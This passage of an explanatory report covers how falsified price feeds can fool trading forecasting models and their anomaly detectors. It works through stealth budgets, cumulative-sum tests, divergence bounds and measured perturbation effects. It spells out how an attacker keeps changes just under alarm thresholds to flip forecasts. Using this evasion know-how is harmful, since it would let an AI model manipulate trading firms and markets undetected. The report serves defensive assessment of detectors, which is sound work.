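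Many checks therefore estimate volatility continuously. A standard formula gives recent returns more weight than old ones:

$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.94\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.06\,r_{t-1}^2$$

The new variance estimate is 94% of the old one plus 6% of the latest squared return. If the estimated standard deviation of the $100 share starts at its usual eight cents and the price then moves 24 cents a minute for ten minutes, the estimate rises to about 17 cents and a five-standard-deviation limit rises from 40 cents to 87. The firm wants the limit to widen in a real burst of trading, but if the ten moves were false, a larger false move can now pass the check.

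Slow drift can also evade such a check, because the average moves with it. Suppose the program compares each one-minute close with the average of the previous 20, and a false feed rises by one cent a minute relative to the true price. After an hour the feed is 60 cents too high, but the average lags the drift by only about ten minutes, so the drift adds only about ten cents to the measured deviation. The share's ordinary movements produce deviations from the 20-minute average with a standard deviation of about 21 cents, which is enough to hide the drift.

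Giving the check a longer memory is of limited help. Over n minutes the drift adds up to n cents, while the share's normal price movement has a standard deviation of eight times the square root of n cents. The drift would take 576 minutes to reach three standard deviations, but the session lasts only 390. Comparing the prices with an independent feed would reveal the 60-cent difference at once, unless the attacker has altered that feed too.

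A firm can limit how fast its thresholds adapt. It might stop updating them after an alarm, or take the normal volatility for 10:15 from the same time on earlier days. Both methods cause many false alarms when the market really does become turbulent. Estimating current volatility from an independent feed avoids some of these alarms, because the thresholds can adapt to real turbulence without letting false moves in the main feed widen them.

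### After the alarm

The mildest response to an alarm is to drop the suspect value. If a model needs 25 consecutive one-minute records, one missing record affects 25 forecasts in a row. At a false alarm rate of 1%, with alarms occurring at random, about 22% of 25-minute windows contain at least one rejected record. The firm would have to give up those forecasts or fill the gaps.

Repeating the last accepted price fills the gaps left by rejected prices, but it creates false data. Brownlees and Gallo warn that carrying old prices forward produces long runs of zero returns, which distort later analysis, and they prefer to mark such values as missing. In the first section, the two-price momentum rule used the true closes of $100.05 and $100.02 to forecast a fall. If a check wrongly rejects the second close and the program repeats $100.05, the score becomes zero and the rule makes no forecast.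 The change to the next price then covers two minutes of movement and may set off another alarm.

Holding a price works well for a brief glitch like the SK Hynix trade, but in a real crash it keeps the program trading on an outdated price. A firm could set a time limit on held prices.

Switching to a backup feed keeps the model running if the backup does not have the same fault. The Stack reported that the Consolidated Tape Association solved its problem in June 2024 by moving to a second data centre that was still running the previous version of the software. If both centres had installed the update that morning, the move might not have helped.

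A program can also continue with smaller orders. This limits the loss from a wrong forecast and gives up only part of the profit if the alarm was false. Selling existing holdings is more drastic, because the firm would be trading while it doubts its prices, and the sales can move the market.

Stopping trading altogether gives the most protection but gives up the most profit. With 12 real alarms among 1,962, stopping after every alarm pays only if the average loss it prevents in a real attack is more than 160 times the average profit it gives up on a false alarm. Few firms would stop for a single odd price on those terms. Stopping is easier to justify when several checks fail together or one feed disagrees with another for many minutes, since such alarms are less likely to be chance. A firm can therefore respond in stages, dropping or holding one value at first, switching source if the alarms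 repeat, reducing orders while staff investigate, and stopping if nobody can establish which price is true.

### The pauses of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes during the afternoon. Many automated trading systems paused when prices moved beyond preset limits, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, published that September by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator. The pauses gave traders and risk managers time to assess the situation, and one of their concerns was that the extreme prices might come from erroneous data.

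Some firms resumed trading with wider spreads or smaller orders, but many withdrew completely. As buyers and sellers disappeared, the remaining orders executed at quotes that nobody had expected to use, and some shares traded at one cent or at $100,000. Almost any input check would discard such quotes, as it would General Electric's $75.40 offer, but that afternoon they were the prices of real trades. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

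The CFTC and SEC staffs traced the start of the fall to a large sale of stock-index futures in an already nervous market. The trading firms' pauses made the fall worse because so many firms paused together. It is prudent for one firm to wait until it can trust its data, but when many firms use similar limits and see the same fall, their separate decisions to pause remove orders that would otherwise slow it. The staffs did not regard data delays as the main cause of the crash, but they concluded that uncertainty about market data can strongly influence what trading firms do.

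This matters for the choice of threshold because the worst false alarms occur close together. A firm that tests its checks on quiet months may find that each pause costs little, then discover that its program stops on the day trading is most profitable or the firm most needs to sell.

### What the rules require

The main rules on automated trading focus on the orders a firm sends. The European Union's RTS 6 regulation requires firms that trade by algorithm to block orders with unusual prices, values or volumes, limit the number of messages they send, and be able to cancel all their open orders at once. The American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with exchange access to reject orders that exceed set credit limits or whose price, size or duplication of an earlier order suggests an error.

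Neither rule requires a firm to test whether an incoming price is plausible before a forecasting model uses it. RTS 6 comes closest, because it requires a firm to test that its system correctly processes data from a trading venue and to protect the integrity and authenticity of its data. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires financial firms to detect anomalous activity in their computer systems. A supervisor could read these duties as a reason to expect input checks, but the duties do not set a limit on price changes or a false alarm rate, and they do not require a second feed.

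FIA's advice to test whether market data are reasonable goes further, but it is voluntary. Order controls may also depend on the data they are supposed to guard against. For example, a rule that blocks any order more than 5% from the market price will compare orders with a false price if it takes that price from the altered feed. A firm can avoid this by taking the reference price for its order controls from a different source than the one that supplies its forecasting model.

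## Calculating how large a change can pass unnoticed

A firm sets its thresholds to keep false alarms tolerable, and those thresholds also determine how large a change can pass unnoticed. For a check that tests one return at a time, the limit works out to a few cents on the $100 share. A firm that tests many returns together can detect smaller changes if the attacker keeps repeating them.

### Stealth as a limit on alarms

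Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, require a stealthy attack to satisfy this condition at every time step:

$$P(\text{alarm under attack}) \le \alpha + \Delta\alpha$$

Here α is the detector's false alarm rate on untouched data and Δα is a small allowance, which Anand and Pappas set to zero in their study of electricity forecasts.

The calculation includes an allowance because a firm can only count alarms, and the count varies by chance. At a false alarm rate of 1%, checking one share every minute produces an average of 3.9 false alarms a session, with a standard deviation of about two. If an attack raised the rate to 1.24%, the average would rise to 4.8. The firm would need about 18 sessions before the total excess reached two standard deviations.

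### One return at a time

Take a check that divides each residual by its standard deviation and raises an alarm when the result is more than 2.576 in either direction. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the false alarm rate is 1%. An attacker who adds a fixed shift of d standard deviations changes the alarm rate to

$$P(\text{alarm}) = \Phi(d - 2.576) + \Phi(-d - 2.576)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The two terms are the alarms on either side, each 0.5% when d is zero. A shift of 0.25 raises one to 1.0% and lowers the other to 0.24%, so the total goes up only to 1.24%.

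The table uses the return's full eight-cent standard deviation for the residual on the $100 share, because one-minute returns are so hard to predict. The last column replaces the normal distribution with the heavy-tailed Student t distribution from the discussion of thresholds, at the same volatility and 1% false alarm rate.

| Shift in standard deviations | Shift on the $100 share | Alarm rate, normal residuals | Alarm rate, Student t, three degrees of freedom |
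|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 cents | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 cents | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 8 cents | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 16 cents | 28% | 5% |
| 3 | 24 cents | 66% | 28% |
| 5 | 40 cents | 99% | 97% |

For small shifts, the number of extra alarms grows with the square of the shift, so cutting the firm's allowance for extra alarms to a quarter only halves the shift that can pass unnoticed. With normally distributed residuals, an allowance of one percentage point permits a shift of about four cents, and an allowance of a quarter of a point permits about two.

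Heavy tails help the attacker because the firm has to raise its threshold from about 21 cents to 27 to keep the same false alarm rate. Anand and colleagues checked their assumption of normality with a standard statistical test, and 32 of 34 data channels passed for their main detector. The data came from a simulated power network to which they had added normally distributed noise, so the result is weak evidence about share prices.

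The table is also calculated for an attacker who adds the same shift whatever the true price is. An interceptor who sees each price before passing it on could vary the shift with the price. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, consider an attacker who knows the prediction and the threshold and keeps every false reading just inside the limit. Against the one-return check, such an attacker could report returns up to 20 cents from the prediction every minute without raising an alarm. The lack of alarms would be weak evidence of tampering, since only about 2% of sessions have none by chance. A firm that examined the residuals would have much stronger evidence, because the false readings would leave residuals clustered near the threshold, unlike ordinary ones.

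### Changes in price and changes in return

The $100 share's one-minute volatility is 0.08%, which corresponds to about 25% a year. The change that Nehemya and colleagues tested was a quarter of that one-minute figure, or 0.02%, but they changed prices, while the table above describes changes to returns.

Suppose an attacker raises every price by two cents from 10:00 onwards. The 10:00 return is two cents too high, and every later return is correct until the attack stops, when one return is two cents too low. A check on returns can detect the attack only at those two points, whether it lasts ten minutes or two hours. If the attacker instead adds 0.02 percentage points to every return, the check can detect the attack at any minute, and after 25 minutes the false price is about 50 cents too high.

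Opposite changes to neighbouring prices are easier to detect. In the momentum example, they altered the return between the closes by four cents, or half a standard deviation, which gives an alarm rate of 2.0% instead of 1.2%. An assessor who reads that a perturbation was "0.02%" therefore needs to work out how much it changes the quantity the check measures.

### A budget for several residuals

A detector can also test a group of residuals together. If the residuals are independent, it divides each by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. For correlated residuals, the general form is

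$$g = z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$$

where z is the list of residuals and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each one varies and how they move together. On untouched normal data, g follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are residuals. Adding a list of fixed shifts δ turns this into a non-central chi-square distribution, whose extra parameter is

$$\lambda = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

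For independent residuals, λ is the sum of the squared shifts, each measured in standard deviations. The alarm rate always rises with λ, so the limit on alarms becomes a limit on λ. Anand and colleagues define the attacker's budget as

$$\lambda^* = \sup\{\lambda \ge 0 : 1 - F_{n,\lambda}(\tau) \le \alpha + \Delta\alpha\}$$

where F is the cumulative distribution of g for n residuals and τ is the threshold. The budget is the largest λ that keeps the alarm rate within the allowance. In one of their simulations, with three sensors and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, they used a budget of 0.385, which raises the alarm rate to a little under 1%.

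When 25 one-minute returns are tested together at a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold is 44.3. If the alarm rate is allowed to double to 2%, the squared shifts, measured in standard deviations, can add up to about 1.7. That permits a shift of 0.26 standard deviations, or 2.1 cents, in every return, or a shift of 1.3 standard deviations, or about ten cents, in a single return. The one-return check permits four cents for the same doubling of the alarm rate, so the joint test is stricter on changes spread over the window and more lenient on a single jump.

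Anand and colleagues also derive the best way to spend the budget. If c lists how strongly each residual affects the quantity that the attacker wants to move, the optimal shifts are

$$\delta^* = \sqrt{\lambda^*}\,\frac{\Sigma c}{\sqrt{c^\top \Sigma c}}$$

The formula was derived for attacks on a control system's estimate of its own state, but it also applies to a linear forecasting model that takes returns as inputs. The largest change in the model's score is the score's ordinary standard deviation multiplied by the square root of λ*. With a budget of 1.7, the attacker can move the score by 1.3 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed around zero, that would turn about four in five forecasts of a fall into forecasts of a rise.

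That figure assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and that the pattern lines up with the window. It also applies to only one detector. In the same paper, a second detector caught attacks built to pass the first. A firm could, for instance, test the model's score as well as its inputs. A shift of 1.3 standard deviations in the score would trigger a check with a 1% false-alarm rate about 10% of the time, compared with 2% for the joint test.

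### What repetition reveals

Averaging removes noise but keeps a repeated pattern. If an attacker adds 0.25 standard deviations to the same return in each of N windows, the average over those windows stands out by

$$0.25\sqrt{N}$$

standard deviations. After 100 windows the pattern stands out by 2.5, and a check with a 1% false alarm rate detects it 47% of the time. After 400 windows it stands out by 5, and the detection rate is 99%. A session contains only 15 full windows of 25 minutes that do not overlap, so collecting 100 takes about seven sessions and 400 takes about 27.

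The firm can detect the attack much sooner if the attacker shifts all 25 returns by that amount. A joint test on the average window combines the evidence from every position, and λ grows by about 1.56 with each window. After 25 windows, which is less than two sessions, the test would detect the attack about 93% of the time. The firm could run this test without knowing the pattern, but it would need to know where each window starts. Otherwise, it would have to try the possible starting points and accept more false alarms.

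An attacker who alters many shares at once supplies the repetitions immediately. If 500 shares carried the same shift and their returns were independent, the shift would move their average one-minute return by 5.6 of that average's standard deviations. Real shares move together, which makes the shift harder to detect. If each share has a correlation of 0.6 with the index and the shares have nothing else in common, the figure is only about 0.4, because averaging does not remove the market's movement. Subtracting the index's movement, taken from a feed the attacker does not control, raises it to about 7.

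A firm can also accumulate evidence as it arrives. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a lecture at the University of the Aegean, describes the cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running total of the residuals z after subtracting a constant k from each:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The total stays near zero on untouched data and climbs if the residuals are persistently too high. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. For a given average time between false alarms, detection is quickest when k is half the shift the firm wants to find.

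Suppose an attacker raises every return by 0.25 standard deviations and the firm accepts one false alarm per share per session. A cumulative-sum test tuned to that shift takes about 59 minutes on average to raise an alarm, by a standard approximation that Bourazas gives. A check that examines each return separately, also only for upward shifts, takes about 185 minutes. After 59 minutes, the false price is about $1.18 too high.

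The single check reacts sooner than the cumulative-sum test to shifts above 2.5 standard deviations, according to a comparison at common default settings in JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a post on the statistics software maker's blog. A firm could run both. If they check only returns, neither will find a constant error in the price level, but a cumulative-sum test on the difference between two price feeds could.

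Urbina and colleagues compared detectors at a water-treatment testbed, where an attacker falsified a tank's level readings to make it overflow. They measured how much damage an undetected attacker could do when each detector had the same average time between false alarms. Counting detected attacks would have been pointless, because their attacker adapts to each threshold and always stays below it. When a detector tested each reading separately, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. A cumulative-sum test prevented the spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes. This is a good way for trading firms to compare detectors, although a tank's water level is far easier to predict than a share price.

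### A limit on every possible test

These results all apply to particular detectors. A more general calculation gives a limit on what any test could achieve, including one the firm has not thought of. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses it to work out how much a radio operator can transmit without an eavesdropper noticing the signal in the noise.

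The limit depends on the total variation distance V between the distributions of true and altered data, which is half the area between their two probability curves. It is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they do not overlap. For any test,

$$P(\text{alarm under attack}) - \alpha \;\le\; V \;\le\; \sqrt{D/2}$$

The second inequality is Pinsker's bound. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For a normal residual shifted by d standard deviations, D is d²/2. D adds up over independent observations, so N independent residuals, each shifted by 0.25 standard deviations, give a Pinsker bound of 0.125 times the square root of N.

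| Independent residuals carrying the shift | How far the pattern stands out | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Total variation limit | Pinsker bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.2% | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 9.2% | 0.47 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 47% | 0.79 | 1.25 |
| 400 | 5 | 99% | 0.99 | 2.5 |

A Pinsker bound above one is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds one. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) instead uses the bound √(1 − e⁻ᴰ), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This bound is always below one, and for 100 residuals it is 0.98.

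The total variation limit can also overstate what a usable detector achieves. With one residual, the limit allows a gap of ten percentage points between the detection and false alarm rates. The test that reaches this gap detects 55% of the altered values but raises false alarms on 45% of the true ones. At a false alarm rate of 1%, even a test designed for the direction of the shift detects only 1.9% of the altered values.

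Researchers use the same quantities to define stealth without assuming a particular detector. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) calls an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than random guessing, which requires D to be zero. This standard is very demanding, so *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) permits a small average divergence per time step. The 2022 paper instead sets a limit that stays fixed however long the attack lasts.

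The difference matters when changes are repeated. A shift of 0.25 standard deviations in every return has a divergence of 0.031 per step, so it would stay within a per-step limit of 0.031 indefinitely, although 400 repetitions make detection almost certain. If 0.031 were the limit for all 400 returns together, each shift could be only 0.0125 standard deviations. On the $100 share that is a tenth of a cent, less than the one-cent tick. However, *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) warns that divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over short periods.

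The table's detection rates also depend on assumptions that do not hold in real markets, such as the firm knowing the pattern of shifts. Bash and colleagues consider a sender who chooses each shift's sign at random and keeps the choices secret. For 400 residuals with shifts of 0.25, their bound on the total variation is 0.44, compared with 0.99 for a known pattern. An attacker on a forecasting model cannot freely choose signs at random, because the signs have to suit the model and the effects of random ones mostly cancel out.

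The calculation also assumes that observations are independent. Bourazas gives the example of a cumulative-sum test designed to raise a false alarm every 200 observations. If each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the false alarms come every 38 observations, and at −0.5 they come every 743. Trade prices that bounce between bid and ask create negative correlation, though it is usually weaker than this. The usual remedy is to model the correlation and test the residuals.

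Volatility also changes over time. If it triples, a two-cent shift equals 0.08 standard deviations instead of 0.25, and the firm needs nine times as many windows to detect it as reliably.

### Limits on size and limits on detection

Most research on adversarial perturbations limits the size of the change. Anand and Pappas argue that it is more realistic to require the change to evade a detector, because real attackers need to avoid notice and have no reason to keep to an arbitrary size. The two restrictions permit different attacks. For a bond fund that normally moves 0.01% a minute, a 0.02% change in a return is two standard deviations, and the one-return check would detect it 28% of the time. For a share that normally moves 0.4% a minute, a 0.2% change is half a standard deviation.

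Anand and Pappas also show that a detector can miss changes that any size limit would catch. For example, if a filter outputs the latest value minus twice the previous one, an error that doubles every minute does not affect the output after the first step, so a detector that checks only the output misses it. An error of a hundredth of a cent would grow to more than $100 in 20 minutes. Their forecasting model contains filters that could have this weakness, and they found a milder case in a simplified model they had trained. A fixed limit on the price would stop the error long before it reached $100, which is a good reason to keep simple checks alongside trained ones.

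Avoiding detection can also make an attack less effective. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, give an example in which a system sees one of two states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds, and chooses an action. An attacker who always reports the wrong state cuts the system's average reward from 1 to 0 but reverses the frequencies of the two states, which makes the attack detectable. To preserve the frequencies, the attacker must report the more common state correctly half the time, and the average reward falls only to 1/6. In simulated control tasks, a detector with a 3% false alarm rate caught conventional size-limited attacks almost every time, but rarely caught attacks that the researchers had trained to keep the statistics of the data nearly unchanged.

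Anand and Pappas compared the autoencoder and the residual check on the electricity data. For each detector, they retrained a forecasting model on attacked data, then attacked it again, increasing the perturbation until the detector's score reached the threshold. They also tested a model with a conventional limit on perturbation size.

| Restriction on the attack | Size of attack | Mean error without attack | Mean error under attack | Error under attack per unit of size | Added error per unit of size |
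|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 634 | 46.4 | 224.9 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Residual check | 236 | 46.2 | 107.9 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Size limit | 397 | 46.4 | 153.9 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The figures only weakly support Anand and Pappas's conclusion that the autoencoder gives stronger protection, which they base on its lower error per unit of attack size. The autoencoder let through a much larger attack, and the total error was twice as high. The ratios of 0.35 and 0.46 also include the error the models make without any attack. The last column subtracts that error, which reverses the order and leaves only small differences.

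The autoencoder produced about 20 times as many false alarms as the residual check and still permitted more damage. The residual check did better on both counts by the standard that Urbina and colleagues propose.

Part of the residual check's advantage comes from the design of the experiment. In the published attack algorithm, the check compares the 12 hourly forecasts with their target values and stops the attack when the square root of the summed squared errors passes 400. This limit alone keeps the mean error below about 115, and the measured error was 108. A trading firm could not run such a check in time because it needs the future prices being forecast.

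The results also varied greatly between kinds of data. Under an autoencoder check, attacks on the original models raised the mean error almost sixfold for San Francisco traffic, by about 14% for river flow and by 0.3% for American births. None of the data were prices, so the experiments do not show how much error an attack could cause in a price forecast without being detected.

Anand and Pappas also tried a simpler attack on the same data. They multiplied all the inputs by one factor, chosen to stay within the residual check's threshold, without using the model's gradients. For births, this produced a mean error of 922, compared with 380 for the gradient-based attack. The results may not carry over to a forecasting model that uses only the returns within a window of prices, because multiplying every price in the window by the same factor would leave those returns, and therefore the forecast,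 unchanged.

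## Measuring what a change of that size does to the forecast

A change of two cents in each price of the $100 share will usually pass the input checks. Its effect on the forecast depends on the model, and the only way to measure it is to run the model on altered test data. Few researchers have done this with share prices. In the study closest to a real trading feed, altering one-minute prices by about 0.02% turned most forecasts of a fall into forecasts of a rise. Studies of daily prices used larger percentage changes.

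### Plotting damage against size

A curve of forecast damage against perturbation size shows what would happen at half or double a given size, which a success rate at a single size does not. An assessor should give the size both as a percentage of price and as a multiple of normal volatility, since a 0.5% change is very large for a one-minute price but ordinary for a daily one.

The measure of damage has to match the attacker's aim. In Luszczynski's tests on daily prices, with changes of up to 2%, an attack designed to maximise error raised the forecasting model's average error by 57% but the slope of its forecasts by only 3%. An attack designed to steepen the forecasts doubled their slope and raised the error by 5%. A firm that tracked only forecast error would hardly have noticed the second attack, although steeper forecasts are more useful to someone who wants the firm to buy.

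Forecast error also has to be measured against a reference. An attacker doesn't know future prices, so the attack in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) pushes the forecast as far as possible from what the model would have predicted without the attack. An assessor with historical data can still compare the resulting forecast with the actual price.

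Each plot needs a second curve for random changes of equal size. To produce it, the assessor keeps the magnitude of every change, chooses each sign at random, repeats this many times and plots the average and the range. If the two curves lie close together, the model is simply unstable, and ordinary data errors will harm it too. The comparison works only if the sizes are equal. *TraderBench* (2026), a test of AI trading agents on cryptocurrency prices, specifies random noise with a standard deviation of 2% but describes its crafted false signals only by type. A difference in score between the two could therefore come from size alone.

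A third curve should show a simple deliberate change, such as a steady tilt. Anand and Pappas found that multiplying all the inputs by the same factor sometimes did more harm than a gradient-based attack.

The computed curve shows only the damage that one attack method found. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six general-purpose forecasting models with several methods. On solar-power data, a gradient-based attack raised the error of the TimeMoE model by 65%, while a method that only tries changes and keeps the ones that work raised it by 143%. An assessor should therefore run several attacks and plot the worst result at each size.

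Finally, a vertical line on the chart marks the size of change at which the input check's alarm rate starts to exceed the firm's allowance. The firm could suffer the damage shown to the left of that line without noticing.

### A price feed altered by 0.02%

Nehemya and colleagues tested how altering a price feed affects a forecast. They used one-minute records of S&P 500 shares from September 2017 to February 2018 and trained three neural networks on the data up to 1 January. One has five fully connected layers, one has a convolutional layer that detects local patterns, and one processes the inputs in sequence.

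They then fitted a universal perturbation, which is one fixed list of price changes, to 120 windows of 25 minutes each from 2 to 4 January. The algorithm starts with no change and goes through the windows in batches. Whenever too few windows in a batch produce the forecast "rise", it searches for the smallest addition that would correct this, adds it to the perturbation and shrinks the total if it exceeds the size limit. It stops when enough of the 120 windows produce a "rise". The researchers then added the finished perturbation to windows from the following six weeks.

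A two-cent change can matter because the models' inputs include the change in average price from one five-minute block to the next and the slope of prices within each block. If the perturbation raises one block by two cents and lowers the block before it by two, the change between their averages is four cents too high. On the $100 share, that is about 27% of this input's normal standard deviation. Tilting the prices within a block can alter the slope by up to 1.2 cents a minute, or 29% of the slope's standard deviation. Many such changes, made in the direction the model responds to, can together alter the forecast.

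In the main experiment, which used five stocks, the altered data produced a forecast of "rise" in more than 92% of windows on average. Random changes of the same size moved the percentage of "rise" forecasts by no more than two points on average. A further experiment compared 15 stocks in three price groups.

| Average share price | Average change | Forecasts of a rise under attack | Forecasts flipped by the attack | Forecasts flipped by random changes |
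|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 26.6 cents | 91.4% | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| $545 | 15.2 cents | 89.6% | 39.6% | 16.0% |
| $141 | 3.6 cents | 93.9% | 43.9% | 18.1% |

The 92% overstates the attack's effect because half the windows in each test set came before a real rise. A model that forecast rises as often as they occurred would score 50% without an attack, so the attack added about 40 percentage points.

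The figures in the last two columns make sense as flip rates, the share of forecasts that differ from the model's forecast on untouched data. The paper calls them the untargeted fooling rate and defines it as the percentage of inputs that the model misclassified. They cannot be errors against the real price movement, because the untouched models were already wrong about a third of the time and random noise would not have halved their errors. In every group, the rate of "rise" forecasts minus the flip rate is almost exactly 50%, as one would expect if the untouched models forecast a rise half the time and the attack almost never turned a rise into a fall. On that reading, the attack reversed between 79% and 88% of the "fall" forecasts.

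Random changes reversed about one forecast in six, which is a lot for an error of 0.02%. They hardly affected the number of "rise" forecasts because they flipped about as many in one direction as in the other. Nehemya and colleagues conclude that random noise has no major effect on the models. That is true of the overall direction of the forecasts, but a firm that trades on every forecast would still have about one trade in six reversed.

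### From one point to a curve

Nehemya and colleagues tested only one perturbation size, but a simple model can extend the result to other sizes. It assumes that the forecasting model's scores are normally distributed around zero, that a positive score means "rise", and that the attack raises every score by the same amount. The attack must then raise the scores by 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations to produce the rates in the table. Random changes must typically move the scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations to flip one forecast in six.

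The computed changes were therefore only about two and a half times as strong as random ones, compared with five times in the earlier linear example with 25 equal weights. The ratio is probably lower here because the models condense the prices into five-minute figures and because one fixed pattern has to suit every window. The attacker's main advantage is that the computed changes all push the forecast in the same direction.

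The table below extends the calculation to other sizes, assuming that the score moves in proportion to the perturbation. Only the 0.02% row is close to anything the researchers measured.

| Perturbation size | On the $100 share | Forecasts of a rise under attack | Flipped by the attack | Flipped by random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | half a cent | 64% | 14% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 1 cent | 76% | 26% | 9% |
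| 0.02% | 2 cents | 92% | 42% | 16% |
| 0.04% | 4 cents | 99.7% | 50% | 27% |

On these assumptions, if a check halved the largest change that could pass, three in four forecasts would still point up. The attack would be much weaker in a volatile market. If price moves tripled and the scores grew with them, the same two-cent change would produce a "rise" forecast in only about 68% of windows.

The experiment shows the same tendency. The perturbation worked best in the first test week and gradually less well afterwards, but it was least effective in the fifth week, from 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that a perturbation fitted to normal data is less able to make a model forecast a rise during such falls. An assessor should therefore plot calm and turbulent periods separately, because an average over both would understate the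 damage on an ordinary day.

### How far the result carries over

The three models forecast the direction correctly in about two thirds of the test windows. That is high, given Goldblum and colleagues' remark that profitable models typically beat a simple baseline by only a few percentage points. The attack would have cut this accuracy to between 50% and 59%, assuming the attacked models were still at least as likely to forecast a rise before a real rise as before a real fall.

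Such high accuracy could come from an overlap between a model's inputs and the quantity it forecasts. Nehemya and colleagues say their models forecast the price movement at the end of the next five minutes. If the target were instead the change from one five-minute average to the next, a model could reach about 70% accuracy on purely random prices just by comparing the latest price with its recent average.

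In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report a severe case of overlap between inputs and market labels in their own work on S&P 500 data. They first identified rising, falling and sideways markets from a model's internal state with a perfect score of 1.00. The score fell to 0.398 after they removed the inputs that overlapped with the definition of those markets and a training task that taught the model the same labels. An untrained model scored 0.364. If something similar inflated the accuracy of Nehemya's models, those models' sensitivity to small price changes may not carry over to a model with real forecasting skill.

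To test transfer, Nehemya and colleagues fitted a perturbation to each of the three models and tried it on the other two, using IBM and Apple shares. Between 93% and 95% of the forecasts were "rise", about as many as when the attacker knew the model. But all three models shared the same training data and the same code for preparing inputs, which the researchers consider the likely explanation. The result shows that an attacker may not need to know the network's design, but the experiment did not test models whose inputs are prepared differently. The most exposed firms are those that use a popular open-source program without changing how it prepares inputs.

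Nehemya and colleagues made a model less sensitive by retraining it on altered windows with the correct labels, but this also made it less accurate. When these windows made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of "rise" forecasts under attack fell from more than 90% to around 70%, and accuracy on untouched data fell from almost 70% to slightly below 60%. The retraining removed about half of the attack's effect and about half of the model's advantage over guessing. It also used the attacker's own perturbation, which a real firm would not have.

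### Larger changes to daily prices

Luszczynski attacked N-HiTS, a neural network that combines patterns at several time scales. He trained it on up to ten years of daily prices for 360 S&P 500 shares and tested it on 72 others. The model reads 100 days of prices and forecasts the next 20. He moved the model along a 300-day record and averaged the overlapping forecasts into one 200-day forecast.

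He then altered the prices to make that line steeper, using two definitions of slope. The endpoint slope depends only on the first and last forecasts. The least-squares slope is the slope of the best-fitting straight line, so it reflects the whole trend. In the table, each attack is measured by the slope it was designed to raise, in dollars a day.

| Limit on each price change | Possible change in a daily return | Endpoint slope | Least-squares slope |
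|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | none | 0.0337 | 0.0222 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.0437 (+30%) | 0.0297 (+34%) |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0527 (+56%) | 0.0367 (+65%) |
| 2% | 4% | 0.0676 (+101%) | 0.0496 (+123%) |
| 4% | 8% | 0.0893 (+165%) | 0.0722 (+225%) |

The first half percentage point of change affects the forecast more than the last, so the curve flattens as the changes grow. With a 2% limit, the forecast rise from the start to the end of the 200 days increases from about $6.70 to $13.50. The attacks can also lower the forecast. At the same limit, the downward version of the least-squares attack made the average trend slightly negative.

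As the second column shows, these changes are less subtle than their percentages suggest. Changing the prices on two neighbouring days by 2% in opposite directions changes the return between them by about 4 percentage points. That is about two and a half times the normal standard deviation of daily returns, which was 1.6% in the one share for which Luszczynski gives a figure. The limit is a share of the median price over the 300 days, so a change at the limit is a larger percentage of the day's price when that price is low. Comparing the data with published closing prices would reveal even a 0.5% change.

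Luszczynski did not compare the attacks with random changes. This matters less for slope than for error, because random changes would raise the slope about as often as they lowered it. A more useful comparison would be a simple tilt that lowers the early prices and raises the later ones, which requires no knowledge of the model.

The attack also uses all 300 days at once, including days that come after most of the forecasts. Someone altering a live feed could not do this because the later prices do not exist yet, so the results apply better to an attacker who rewrites stored price history.

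An earlier study, *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, altered 241 daily prices at a time to change a ten-day forecast. It measured perturbation size relative to price:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_x = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{x_i}\right)^2}$$

Here δᵢ is the change to price x on day i. A size of 0.016 allows a change of 1.6% to one price, 0.51% to each of ten prices or 0.16% to each of a hundred. At a size of 0.1, which is 0.64% per price if spread evenly over the window, about 80% of attempts to obtain a chosen "buy" or "sell" signal succeeded. By the same formula, a 0.02% change to each of 25 closing prices has a size of only 0.001.

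The changes in these studies are closer in size when measured against normal price moves than when compared as raw percentages. For the $100 share, a 0.02% change is a quarter of a normal one-minute move. If daily volatility is 1.6%, a 0.5% change is about a third of a normal daily move and a 0.64% change is about two fifths.

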